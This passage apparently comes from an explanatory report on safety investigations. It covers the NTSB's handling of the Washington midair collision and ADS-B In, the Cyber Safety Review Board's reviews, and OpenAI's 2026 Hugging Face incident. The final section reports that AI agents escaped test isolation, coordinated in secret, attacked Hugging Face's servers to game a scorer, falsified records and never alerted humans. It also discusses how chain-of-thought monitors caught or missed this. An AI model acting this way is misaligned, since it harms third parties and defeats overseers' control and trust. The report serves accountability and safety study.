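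The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact, but the spoken alert didn't include the helicopter's direction. Their collision avoidance system could also issue instructions to climb or descend, but its designers had blocked those below 900 feet on descent to prevent nuisance alerts, and the jet was at about 450 feet. The crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

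### The urgent recommendations

On 11 March 2025, six weeks after the collision, the NTSB sent the FAA two urgent recommendations. In A-25-1, it asked the agency to ban helicopters from the stretch of Route 4 near the airport when airplanes were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. In A-25-2, it asked for an alternative helicopter route. Three days later, the FAA deleted that stretch from its charts. On 2 May, the NTSB closed A-25-1 as "Closed, Exceeds Recommended Action" and graded A-25-2 "Open, Acceptable Response". Homendy wrote in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* that the Secretary of Transportation had acted on the recommendations "immediately".

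The FAA had imposed temporary restrictions around the airport immediately after the collision, so the NTSB was partly asking it to make those restrictions permanent. Three days was still fast compared with the years that the NTSB waited for NHTSA. The FAA had drawn the route and could remove it without writing a regulation or making anyone buy equipment.

The FAA could have acted before anyone died. Its own rules required regular reviews of helicopter routes, but the NTSB found that it had not carried them out here, and air traffic staff had repeatedly raised concerns about the risk. The agency had full control over the airspace and could act quickly once it wanted to, but that control had not led it to look for the problem.

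### The final report

The NTSB adopted its final report on 27 January 2026, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Thirty-three went to the FAA, eight to the Army and five to a military board that sets policy on civil airspace. The other four went to the Department of Transportation, its inspector general and RTCA, which writes technical standards for aviation.

The NTSB put the FAA first in the probable cause, for placing the route so close to a runway approach, failing to review it and relying too heavily on visual separation. It then cited the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet. In most of the car crashes, it had put a driver's failure first. Among the contributing factors in the collision, it listed the FAA's failure to implement earlier NTSB recommendations, "including ADS-B In".

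### How ADS-B In works

*Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast* (ADS-B) has two functions. With ADS-B Out, an aircraft transmits its satellite-derived position, altitude and speed at least once a second. With ADS-B In, it receives these transmissions from other aircraft and shows them on a cockpit display, usually with each aircraft's direction of travel. Some systems also give a spoken warning when two paths converge. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020, but it has never required ADS-B In.

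The jet had no ADS-B In. The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out because its transponder was set up incorrectly, and military policy did not require it to. But ground stations relay the positions of aircraft that have only an ordinary transponder, so an ADS-B In display could still have shown the helicopter to the jet's crew.

NTSB staff used recorded position data to simulate the alerts each crew would have heard. The NTSB (2026) published the wording of the jet's two alerts in a news release.

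| Seconds before the collision | Alert | Did the crew receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | To the jet: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" | No, simulated |
| 48 | To the helicopter: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, 2 miles, 500 ft above" | No, simulated |
| 35 | To the jet: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, two miles" | No, simulated |
| 19 | To the jet: "Traffic, traffic" | Yes |

The helicopter's crew had tablets with an app that could have produced the second alert. But Army pilots told investigators that they did not watch their tablets on these low routes, and their helmets could not receive the sound.

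The simulated alerts would have given the crews more time and told them where to look. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to spot an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. By that estimate, the 19 seconds the jet's crew had would have been just about enough if they had known where the helicopter was. It was dim and barely moving in their field of view, against city lights.

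According to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash*, Homendy told a Senate hearing that the accident would not have happened if ADS-B In had been compulsory. She is probably right, since the two crews would have had most of a minute to react. However, the simulation shows only when the alerts would have sounded, not whether pilots busy with a difficult night landing would have spotted the helicopter. ADS-B In also does not indicate which way to turn.

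There is stronger evidence that a different technology, ACAS Xa, could have prevented the collision. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with this newer collision avoidance system, which uses ADS-B data. When the system could issue climb and descend instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of the aircraft coming dangerously close fell by more than 90%. The laboratory assumed that pilots would obey each instruction within five seconds.

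No airline could have bought that protection in 2025. RTCA had completed the standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, but Boeing and Airbus would not fit the system without recognition from European regulators, who gave it only in March 2025. There was also no certified ADS-B In product for this model of jet. Certification keeps untested equipment out of airliners, but it can also delay better safety equipment for years.

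### The FAA's refusals

The NTSB first pressed for ADS-B In in February 2008, when the FAA was planning to require only ADS-B Out. It wrote that having both would make "an immediate and substantial contribution to safety", especially near airports, but the FAA disagreed.

Congress overruled the FAA in 2012, ordering it to start writing a rule that would require ADS-B In at congested airports by 2020. The FAA planned to finish the rule in 2022, but Congress repealed the order in 2018, before the FAA had proposed one. In its probable cause finding, the NTSB blames the FAA for the missing technology and does not mention Congress, which seems too lenient on legislators.

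In 2021, after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska, the NTSB asked the FAA to require ADS-B In for air tours (A-21-15) and for small commuter and charter flights (A-21-17). The FAA replied in 2023 that its existing rules "adequately address the needs of aviation safety", and repeated this in November 2024, 12 weeks before the Washington collision. These replies closely resemble NHTSA's on partial automation. The two recommended requirements would not have put ADS-B In on either aircraft in the Washington collision, because one belonged to a scheduled airline and the other to the Army. Only the broader requirement that the NTSB wanted in 2008 would have covered the jet.

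### The ROTOR and ALERT bills

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, before the NTSB had finished investigating the collision. The bill would have required aircraft to have ADS-B In wherever they already needed ADS-B Out. In February 2026 it fell one vote short in the House, where committee leaders preferred their own broader bill, the ALERT Act. They presented it as a response to all the NTSB's recommendations.

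The NTSB objected to that description. On 26 February it published a letter from its members refusing to support the ALERT Act, along with a comparison of the bill and the NTSB's recommendations. In a table of five kinds of airspace, the NTSB marked ADS-B In as required in all five under the ROTOR Act and in none under the ALERT Act.

That was a little harsh, because the House bill did address the technology. But it required only that aircraft have equipment "capable" of receiving the signals. Outside the busiest airspace, it covered only turbine-powered civil aircraft, and it exempted some older and experimental aircraft. It also left the details to a negotiating committee whose recommendations the FAA would have had to adopt. The NTSB said its investigators believed this section would "seriously harm" their efforts. It suggested that Congress simply order the FAA to carry out the recommendation,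 citing it by number.

Over the following weeks, the criticism led House leaders to meet the NTSB and accept its technical help. The NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) confirmed that the text posted on 24 March would address its recommendations once agencies had carried it out. Shepardson reported that the House passed the new version by 396 votes to 10 in April. The NTSB had unusual leverage over the bill's sponsors because they had invoked its recommendations and it could say publicly that they were wrong. It lacked this leverage over Tesla, which never claimed to be following its advice.

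### Cost and security

Owners would have to pay for the new equipment, which helps explain why the first ALERT Act had gentler terms for small and old aircraft. The cost varies widely. Private pilots often use a portable receiver with a tablet, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), while an airline needs certified equipment in the cockpit. American Airlines has fitted ADS-B In to more than 300 of its Airbus A321s. It told the NTSB that trials with the FAA had made arrivals more efficient, so airlines may recover some of the cost.

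The armed forces raised the security objection because they do not want every flight to broadcast its position. The concern is reasonable for some missions, though the Black Hawk was only on a training flight. It applies to ADS-B Out, but an aircraft can receive other aircraft's signals without revealing its own position. The NTSB also found that ADS-B Out on the helicopter would not have improved the information that either the controller or the jet's crew had that night, because the jet could not receive it.

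The two chambers spent months reconciling their bills, but Congress left for its August recess without a final version. Homendy (2026) wrote at the time, in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps behind the collision.

Negotiators settled the civilian terms in November and the military ones on 7 December 2026. The compromise, still called the ROTOR Act, would require ADS-B In on civil and military aircraft in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions. Routine and proficiency flights would no longer be exempt from ADS-B Out, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) gives 2031 as the deadline for ADS-B In. When leaders announced the deal,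 they expected to attach it to a year-end package, but Congress had not yet voted on it. If it passes, the requirement will take effect 23 years after the NTSB first pressed for it.

### What the FAA has done since the report

The FAA's formal replies to the 2026 recommendations appeared on 18 May, the last day of the 90-day period. A spokesperson told The Air Current that the agency had fully addressed seven of them and planned to fully address more than half by the end of 2027, though the NTSB decides whether a recommendation has been addressed.

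The FAA has moved fastest on matters it controls directly. It suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in most controlled airspace and audited its helicopter charts nationwide. It said it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" many of the other recommendations. It promised to start writing a rule on ADS-B In but noted that Congress might dictate the timing. The Army accepted, at least in intent, all but one of the eight recommendations addressed to it.

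The collision probably did more than the recommendations to change minds. It was the deadliest plane crash on American soil since 2001, it happened within sight of the capital, and the victims' families went to Congress repeatedly. Similarly, the NTSB first called for affordable collision avoidance systems in 1969, but the FAA did not require them on large airliners until 1989, three years after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. Crashes involving partial automation usually kill one or two people at a time, so they rarely create that kind of pressure. But when legislators decided to act in 2025, the NTSB's long-standing position on ADS-B In gave them something specific to enact.

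### What an adoption rate hides

In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, an adoption rate of 88%. That rate combines all modes of transport, so it cannot be used to tell whether aviation does better than highways. The driving-automation cases look much worse. Of the five older recommendations to NHTSA and its parent department that the NTSB closed with the Ford report, it graded two acceptable, or 40%.

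A high rate can also conceal large differences between recommendations, as these aviation examples show.

| What the NTSB asked for | Who would have to change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Close part of Route 4 at certain times (A-25-1, 2025) | The FAA | Done in three days |
| Use two earlier midair collisions in controllers' training (A-16-51, 2016) | The FAA and three companies that run control towers | The companies agreed; the FAA refused |
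| ADS-B In for air tours, commuter and charter flights (A-21-15 and A-21-17, 2021) | Aircraft operators, under an FAA rule | The FAA refused |
| ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is required (A-26-31, 2026) | Nearly all aircraft owners, under an FAA rule or a law | The FAA promised to start a rule; Congress is considering a 2031 deadline |

Deleting a line from a chart counts as much as equipping most of the country's aircraft, so the NTSB could raise its success rate by asking for easier things. If it counts each recipient separately, A-16-51 produced three successes and one failure. But the recipient that did not comply was the agency that runs the national air traffic system, and it took more than six years of letters to establish that the agency would not do so.

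The 88% rate counts only recommendations that the NTSB has closed, and many stay open for years. The rate is based on 76 closures, while the NTSB issued 131 new recommendations in 2025. The grade a recommendation receives at closure does not show how long the recipient took or how far the NTSB lowered its demands. The NTSB may also replace an old recommendation with a new one on the same subject, as it did with the two driver-monitoring recommendations it graded acceptable.

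The NTSB's 2008 call for ADS-B In would not appear in the rate, because it was a comment on a proposed rule and never had a recommendation number.

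## The Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the NTSB

In May 2021, President Joe Biden ordered the creation of a board to review major computer attacks, roughly as the NTSB investigates crashes. Russian hackers had recently broken into several federal agencies through tampered updates to software made by SolarWinds. The Cyber Safety Review Board got its first members in February 2022 and completed three reviews. The Trump administration dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, during its fourth review.

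The board launched with 15 members, according to ITPro's *DHS establishes the nation's first Cyber Safety Review Board*. *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, a 2024 brief from the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, lists government members from the Departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, the FBI, the National Security Agency, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. The White House budget office could add a member when an incident affected those networks. Seven other members came from industry, including Google, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon. Robert Silvers, a senior Homeland Security official, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy.

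| Feature | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order |
| Place in government | Independent agency | Part of the Department of Homeland Security |
| Members | Five, full-time | About 15, all with other jobs |
| Choice of incidents | Set by law for aviation, largely the board's own for roads | Made by the president, the Homeland Security secretary or the director of CISA |
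| Evidence | Subpoenas and rights of inspection | Voluntary cooperation |
| Replies to recommendations | Required from the Secretary of Transportation within 90 days | Required from nobody |

The NTSB mainly investigates accidents, but most serious cyber incidents are crimes or espionage. The board therefore had to concentrate on why the defences failed and leave investigating the attackers to the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

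### SolarWinds and the first two reviews

The government created the board because of SolarWinds and asked it to review that incident first, but the board never reviewed it. Silvers said the White House and the Department of Homeland Security had jointly decided that the board should start with Log4j, a free software component with a newly discovered flaw that left a huge number of systems open to attack. That is a reasonable defence, since the Log4j problem was recent and still spreading. Commentators suspected that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment over its own security, or expected the companies involved to refuse to help a board that could not subpoena them.

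No public evidence settles the question, but whatever the motive, the arrangement was poor because the department that contains CISA helped decide whether anyone would review a failure to protect federal networks. DFRLab also pointed out that the SolarWinds hackers had abused Microsoft's systems for controlling who can log in, as another group did in 2023. An earlier review might have drawn attention to those systems, though it could easily have missed the specific weaknesses the second group used.

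The Log4j review appeared in July 2022. The board found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before its disclosure, and commentators generally praised the report, although its recommendations were broad. The second review, in August 2023, concerned Lapsus$, a criminal group that broke into large companies with familiar tricks such as deceiving their staff. Some experts saw little point in reviewing a group that the industry had already studied. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs at a January hearing that the two reviews had produced advice to "patch stuff" and use better login checks, which people in her field already knew (*The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

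The Lapsus$ review influenced a regulator. In November 2023, the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against SIM swapping, in which a fraudster gets a phone company to move a victim's number to another phone. The commission's chair said publicly that the board had recommended action and the commission was taking it. This is better evidence of influence than the NTSB usually gets from NHTSA. The effect of the Log4j review is harder to trace. A later proposal that federal contractors list the components in their software matched the board's advice, but the agencies that proposed it cited the 2021 executive order instead.

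### The Microsoft intrusion

The third review was much more critical of a single company. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

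The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the hackers got in. When a person logs in to webmail, an identity service issues a token, a sort of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail system checks the signature and opens the mailbox. The hackers had one of Microsoft's signing keys, so they could make their own tokens. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and business keys in the same place without properly updating the software that distinguished them, so the consumer key opened government mailboxes too.

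Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021. It was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after a large outage linked to the process. It had no system to alert staff that an old key was still in use.

The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, because it paid extra for a log of access to individual mailboxes and its staff had written a rule to flag unusual entries. Microsoft, which had not noticed the intrusion, cancelled the key nine days later and then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained it. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know, partly because it lacked the necessary logs. Subpoena power could not have produced those logs, just as it could not have recovered the data that Ford's cars failed to save.

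The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Its best evidence came from Microsoft's competitors, whose practices showed that better security was feasible at the same scale. Google, for example, kept a record of many of the tokens it issued, so it could recognise a forged one. Amazon and Oracle had other protections.

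The board's conclusion about Microsoft's culture rests on more mixed evidence. The board gave seven reasons for it. One was a separate Russian intrusion that the board had not investigated. Another was the importance of Microsoft's products, which is a reason to expect good security but not evidence of a bad culture. The most persuasive reasons were the series of avoidable errors and the company's handling of a mistake in its public account.

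In September 2023, Microsoft published a blog post saying that the hackers had probably found the key in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence that the key was in any such file, and admitted this to the board in November. It told the board that the errors were "not material" and left the post uncorrected. When the board asked about its plans to correct the post, Microsoft replied that describing them would reveal privileged legal advice. Customers spent six months thinking that Microsoft had probably found and fixed the cause before it added a correction on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report.

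### What the board recommended and what Microsoft changed

The board made 25 recommendations, including these:

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Publish a plan, with dates, for security reforms across the company |
| Microsoft | Consider putting new cloud features behind security work until security has improved substantially |
| All cloud providers | Give customers logs of access to their data at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months |
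| All cloud providers | Redesign login systems so that one stolen key cannot open everything |
| All cloud providers | Promptly correct significant errors in public statements |
| CISA | Check each year which protections the main providers use, and publish the results, including any refusal to answer |
| The federal programme that approves cloud services | Re-examine older approvals, and hold special reviews after serious incidents |

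Before the report came out, Microsoft had stopped reserving some detailed logs for customers who paid extra, changed its security leadership and, in November 2023, announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. In May 2024, it said part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. The following month, its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report and was acting on the 16 recommendations that applied to it.

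Microsoft responded far better to the board than Tesla did to the NTSB, although the board had no more power over Microsoft than the NTSB had over Tesla. Microsoft had stronger reasons to cooperate, because the US government was both a victim of the intrusion and a major customer. As with Uber, it is hard to say how much the recommendations added to changes already under way. The clearest effect of the review itself is the corrected blog post, which followed repeated questions from the board. The annual checks that the board wanted from CISA would have let outsiders test whether Microsoft was keeping Smith's promises.

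### Members with other jobs

Adkins, the deputy chair, withdrew from the Microsoft review on the day it was announced because her employer competes with Microsoft. Of the twelve members who took part, eight came from government, and none of the other four worked for a large cloud provider. The board's report still cited Adkins's employer as an example of good practice. Nothing suggests that this was unfair, but a company under review could reasonably worry about it.

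Wheeler compared the Cyber Safety Review Board to a plane crash investigation run by the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and an executive from Delta. Unlike company staff in the NTSB's party system, board members with industry jobs helped decide the findings. Government members also had conflicts of interest, since they might have to criticise their own agencies.

CISA's *CSRB FAQs* (2024) describes the board's safeguards against conflicts of interest. Private members served in a personal capacity, disclosed their finances and took ethics training every year. Department lawyers reviewed possible conflicts in each case, but the board did not publish the standard they applied.

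Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, another witness at the Senate hearing, defended having some members from industry. He argued that a board with no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems it investigated. He wanted a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to withdraw. DFRLab, whose brief Herr helped write, proposed making half the members full-time, including the chair. That would keep current expertise on the board without letting members with outside jobs outvote the full-time ones.

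### The argument over subpoenas

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security proposed legislation that would have made the board permanent and allowed it to subpoena organisations that refused to cooperate. The proposal would have prevented information that a company volunteered from being used against it in enforcement or civil suits. Subpoenaed information would not have had this protection, so companies would have had a good reason to cooperate voluntarily.

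The three witnesses at the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs hearing disagreed about the idea. John Miller, of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 technology companies, made three arguments against it:

- CISA was still writing rules under a 2022 law that would make companies report serious incidents, so nobody yet knew what information the board would lack.
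- Subpoenas would damage CISA's cooperative relationship with industry.
- Board members from private companies might be involved in subpoenaing their competitors.

In reply to the first argument, Herr said that incident reports were like the labels on a set of folders, and the board needed the contents. He also thought a subpoena would be less threatening if it came from a body that could not punish anyone. Wheeler agreed with Miller about competitors and said the existing board "absolutely should not have subpoena power". But she wanted Congress to replace it with an independent agency with full-time investigators and subpoena power.

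Wheeler's position seems the strongest, because it deals with Miller's third objection by changing who would issue the subpoenas. The board reported that Microsoft cooperated fully with its review, but this is weak evidence that the board could manage without subpoenas, since it is one case and Microsoft had unusual reasons to help. If officials passed over SolarWinds because they expected companies to refuse to cooperate, then the lack of subpoena power kept the board from reviewing that incident.

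Senator Richard Blumenthal said the NTSB made excellent recommendations but many went unimplemented, and he asked how a cyber board could avoid the same result. Herr suggested requiring federal agencies to consider the board's findings, and DFRLab proposed a written reply within 90 days. This would have copied the NTSB's arrangement, including its main gap, which is that companies have no duty to answer. Most of the recommendations in the Microsoft review went to companies.

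### The dismissal and the unfinished review

Congress had not put the board into law by the time Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* describes a memo in which the acting Homeland Security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, immediately ended all memberships of several advisory committees, including the board, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". Because the memo covered other committees too, it is weak evidence of hostility to the board's findings. It does show that the board had little protection, since an acting secretary could remove all its members, whereas only Congress could abolish the NTSB.

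The members had been reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign against American telephone networks. Four Democratic senators later wrote that the dismissal had "effectively terminated" the review. Congress has since had to consider remedies without that review. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, reported a September proposal for voluntary security standards for phone companies, made nearly two years after the hacking became public.

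Some critics of the board opposed restoring it in its old form. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked the department to review the board's structure before appointing anyone, because it had "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest".

The board was still empty in November 2026, as Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. Within six days that month, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide, the FAA stopped departures nationwide, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down. Officials did not attribute any of these failures to hackers. The affected organisations mostly investigated themselves, and no federal agency published an account examining the failures together.

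A working board might not have done so either. Its charter could have covered an accidental failure, but it had never reviewed one, and one of three officials would have had to assign it the case. One of those officials is the director of CISA, and Rosenzweig (2026) noted in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that the agency had been without a leader since January 2025.

Members of Congress have proposed two successors, both of which would also investigate AI. One would be part of CISA, which belongs to the department that dismissed the old board, and the other would be independent and have subpoena power. Both bills were still in committee in November, and they will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

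## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had not told these agents to attack anyone. The Cyber Safety Review Board had been without members for 18 months, and no public body had the job of explaining to the public what had gone wrong. OpenAI investigated the incident itself and invited a small outside team to examine part of it.

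### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. It relied on isolated test environments to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past that isolation, coordinated with one another, ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took over parts of OpenAI's research systems.

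Uber had made a similar choice before the Tempe crash by switching off the Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Both companies had a technical reason, and both then relied heavily on the remaining safeguard.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Fortune). On 20 July OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, and it announced this a day later. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and Hugging Face's analysts had counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, in a statement quoted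 in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### The terms of the outside investigation

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed terms with METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests whether AI systems could cause serious harm. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in detail. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

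OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records that the investigators reviewed came from the last week of it. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned about it
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

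OpenAI added the last question. The other six resemble questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. But the agreement excluded much of what the NTSB would normally want to know: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would help. It also excluded the agents' first unauthorised communications, in May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

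The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they asked for records, which OpenAI's staff assembled. The investigators also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

The findings would have been much weaker if OpenAI had kept to the original plan of two days on site. By the end of the second visit, the team had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. To see how much was missing, the investigators picked messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They could trace three of the 15 messages related to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts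 covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some it had already provided. This time the investigators could match 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent. They also discovered for the first time that agents had falsified some of the records. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the access, but it could have refused. An NTSB investigator who suspected that a carmaker had handed over only a third of the relevant data could demand the rest.

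OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except for a high-level account of the scope and terms. It reviewed each of the three main versions, sometimes more than once, and commented on structure, emphasis and tone as well as accuracy. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and it wrote that OpenAI had not.

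A company in an NTSB investigation has no such right to edit the report. METR had to bargain, and it acknowledged that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. It still stood by its conclusions.

The voluntary arrangement's one large advantage was speed. METR published on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, whereas the NTSB took 23 months to report on the Mountain View crash.

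### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found ways to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks soon worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks. But they had read about the test online and believed that the scorer would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the agents could have submitted their flags days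 earlier and received full marks.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to join. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

METR did not attach a probability to each finding, but it explained what each one rests on.

| Finding | Basis | Main reason for doubt |
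|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated | A text search that produced 1,196 transcripts, and the recovered messages | Some agents also communicated elsewhere |
| About 700 joined the attack | An AI model's classification of every transcript | The model may have misjudged some cases |
| The main motive was to learn about the scorer | Agents' written reasoning, largely selected and summarised by AI | The summaries may have adopted the agents' point of view |
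| About 7% of transcripts contain falsified records | An AI search, followed up by further analysis | The search missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher |
| No agent alerted a human | An AI search of every transcript | A rare exception could have escaped it |

The first number is therefore more reliable than the second. METR estimated that its records captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main channel during the week.

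The bigger weakness is that three people could not read all the transcripts, which numbered more than a thousand and in many cases ran to millions of words or word fragments. The three gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked samples. About a tenth of the agents on the channel ran on the same model. METR caught the model making mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. METR also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators, though it saw no specific case of this. It called its answers preliminary and said it was less confident than it would be about a simpler incident.

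The NTSB faced a similar problem at Williston, where only Tesla's software could read the car's log. But the log was a fixed set of measurements that an engineer could check. METR used one of the models under investigation to interpret evidence that other copies of that model had helped to create, and some of that evidence was false. An investigator with legal powers would face the same problem, though more people, more time and another company's model would reduce it.

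### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its findings on the same day. METR had not seen them beforehand, and its task did not include checking them. The two accounts agree on the main events and on the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer, but they differ in emphasis on the motive. OpenAI described agents "looking up solutions online" as a primary driver of the incident, whereas METR thought the search for answers mattered less than the wish to trick the scorer. OpenAI also reported that many agents already had the correct flag but kept attacking Hugging Face, which supports METR's view.

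The difference affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them. OpenAI reported that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. It now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which fits both explanations.

OpenAI covered a longer period than METR and disclosed several missed warnings. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's longer technical report.

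| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent communicating without permission, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp the significance of the communication |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
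| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity | Began stopping the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this list, which is more damaging than anything in METR's report. But the NTSB would probably have spent much of its effort on the decision of 27 June. It would have interviewed the people on call, asked what they knew about the events in May and found out who had the authority to stop a test. OpenAI wrote only that it was still reviewing how its staff had responded. It had brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but METR was not allowed to examine the response.

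OpenAI also wrote that its current monitoring, if it had been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring uses AI to read a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, and flag signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI already used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But for its review of the incident, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this behaviour. If the current system has the same improvements, its success on this incident is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one. An alert is also only useful if somebody acts on it, and in June staff received one and let the test continue.

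### The dispute over scope

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August asking for the agents' logs, among other things. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to material already published, including METR's report. Casar (2026) called this insufficient and wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not the same as releasing the records to the public. He objected that the chosen dates excluded both the events in May and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. He also noted that neither report reproduced the instructions given to the agents.

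Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had asked in 2024 how a cyber board could get its recommendations implemented, raised similar concerns. Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation. He asked whether the company had refused METR and Redwood anything, and why it had provided data for such a short period. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. If OpenAI's agents did write them, METR's one week of data covered only a small part of a much longer period of activity.

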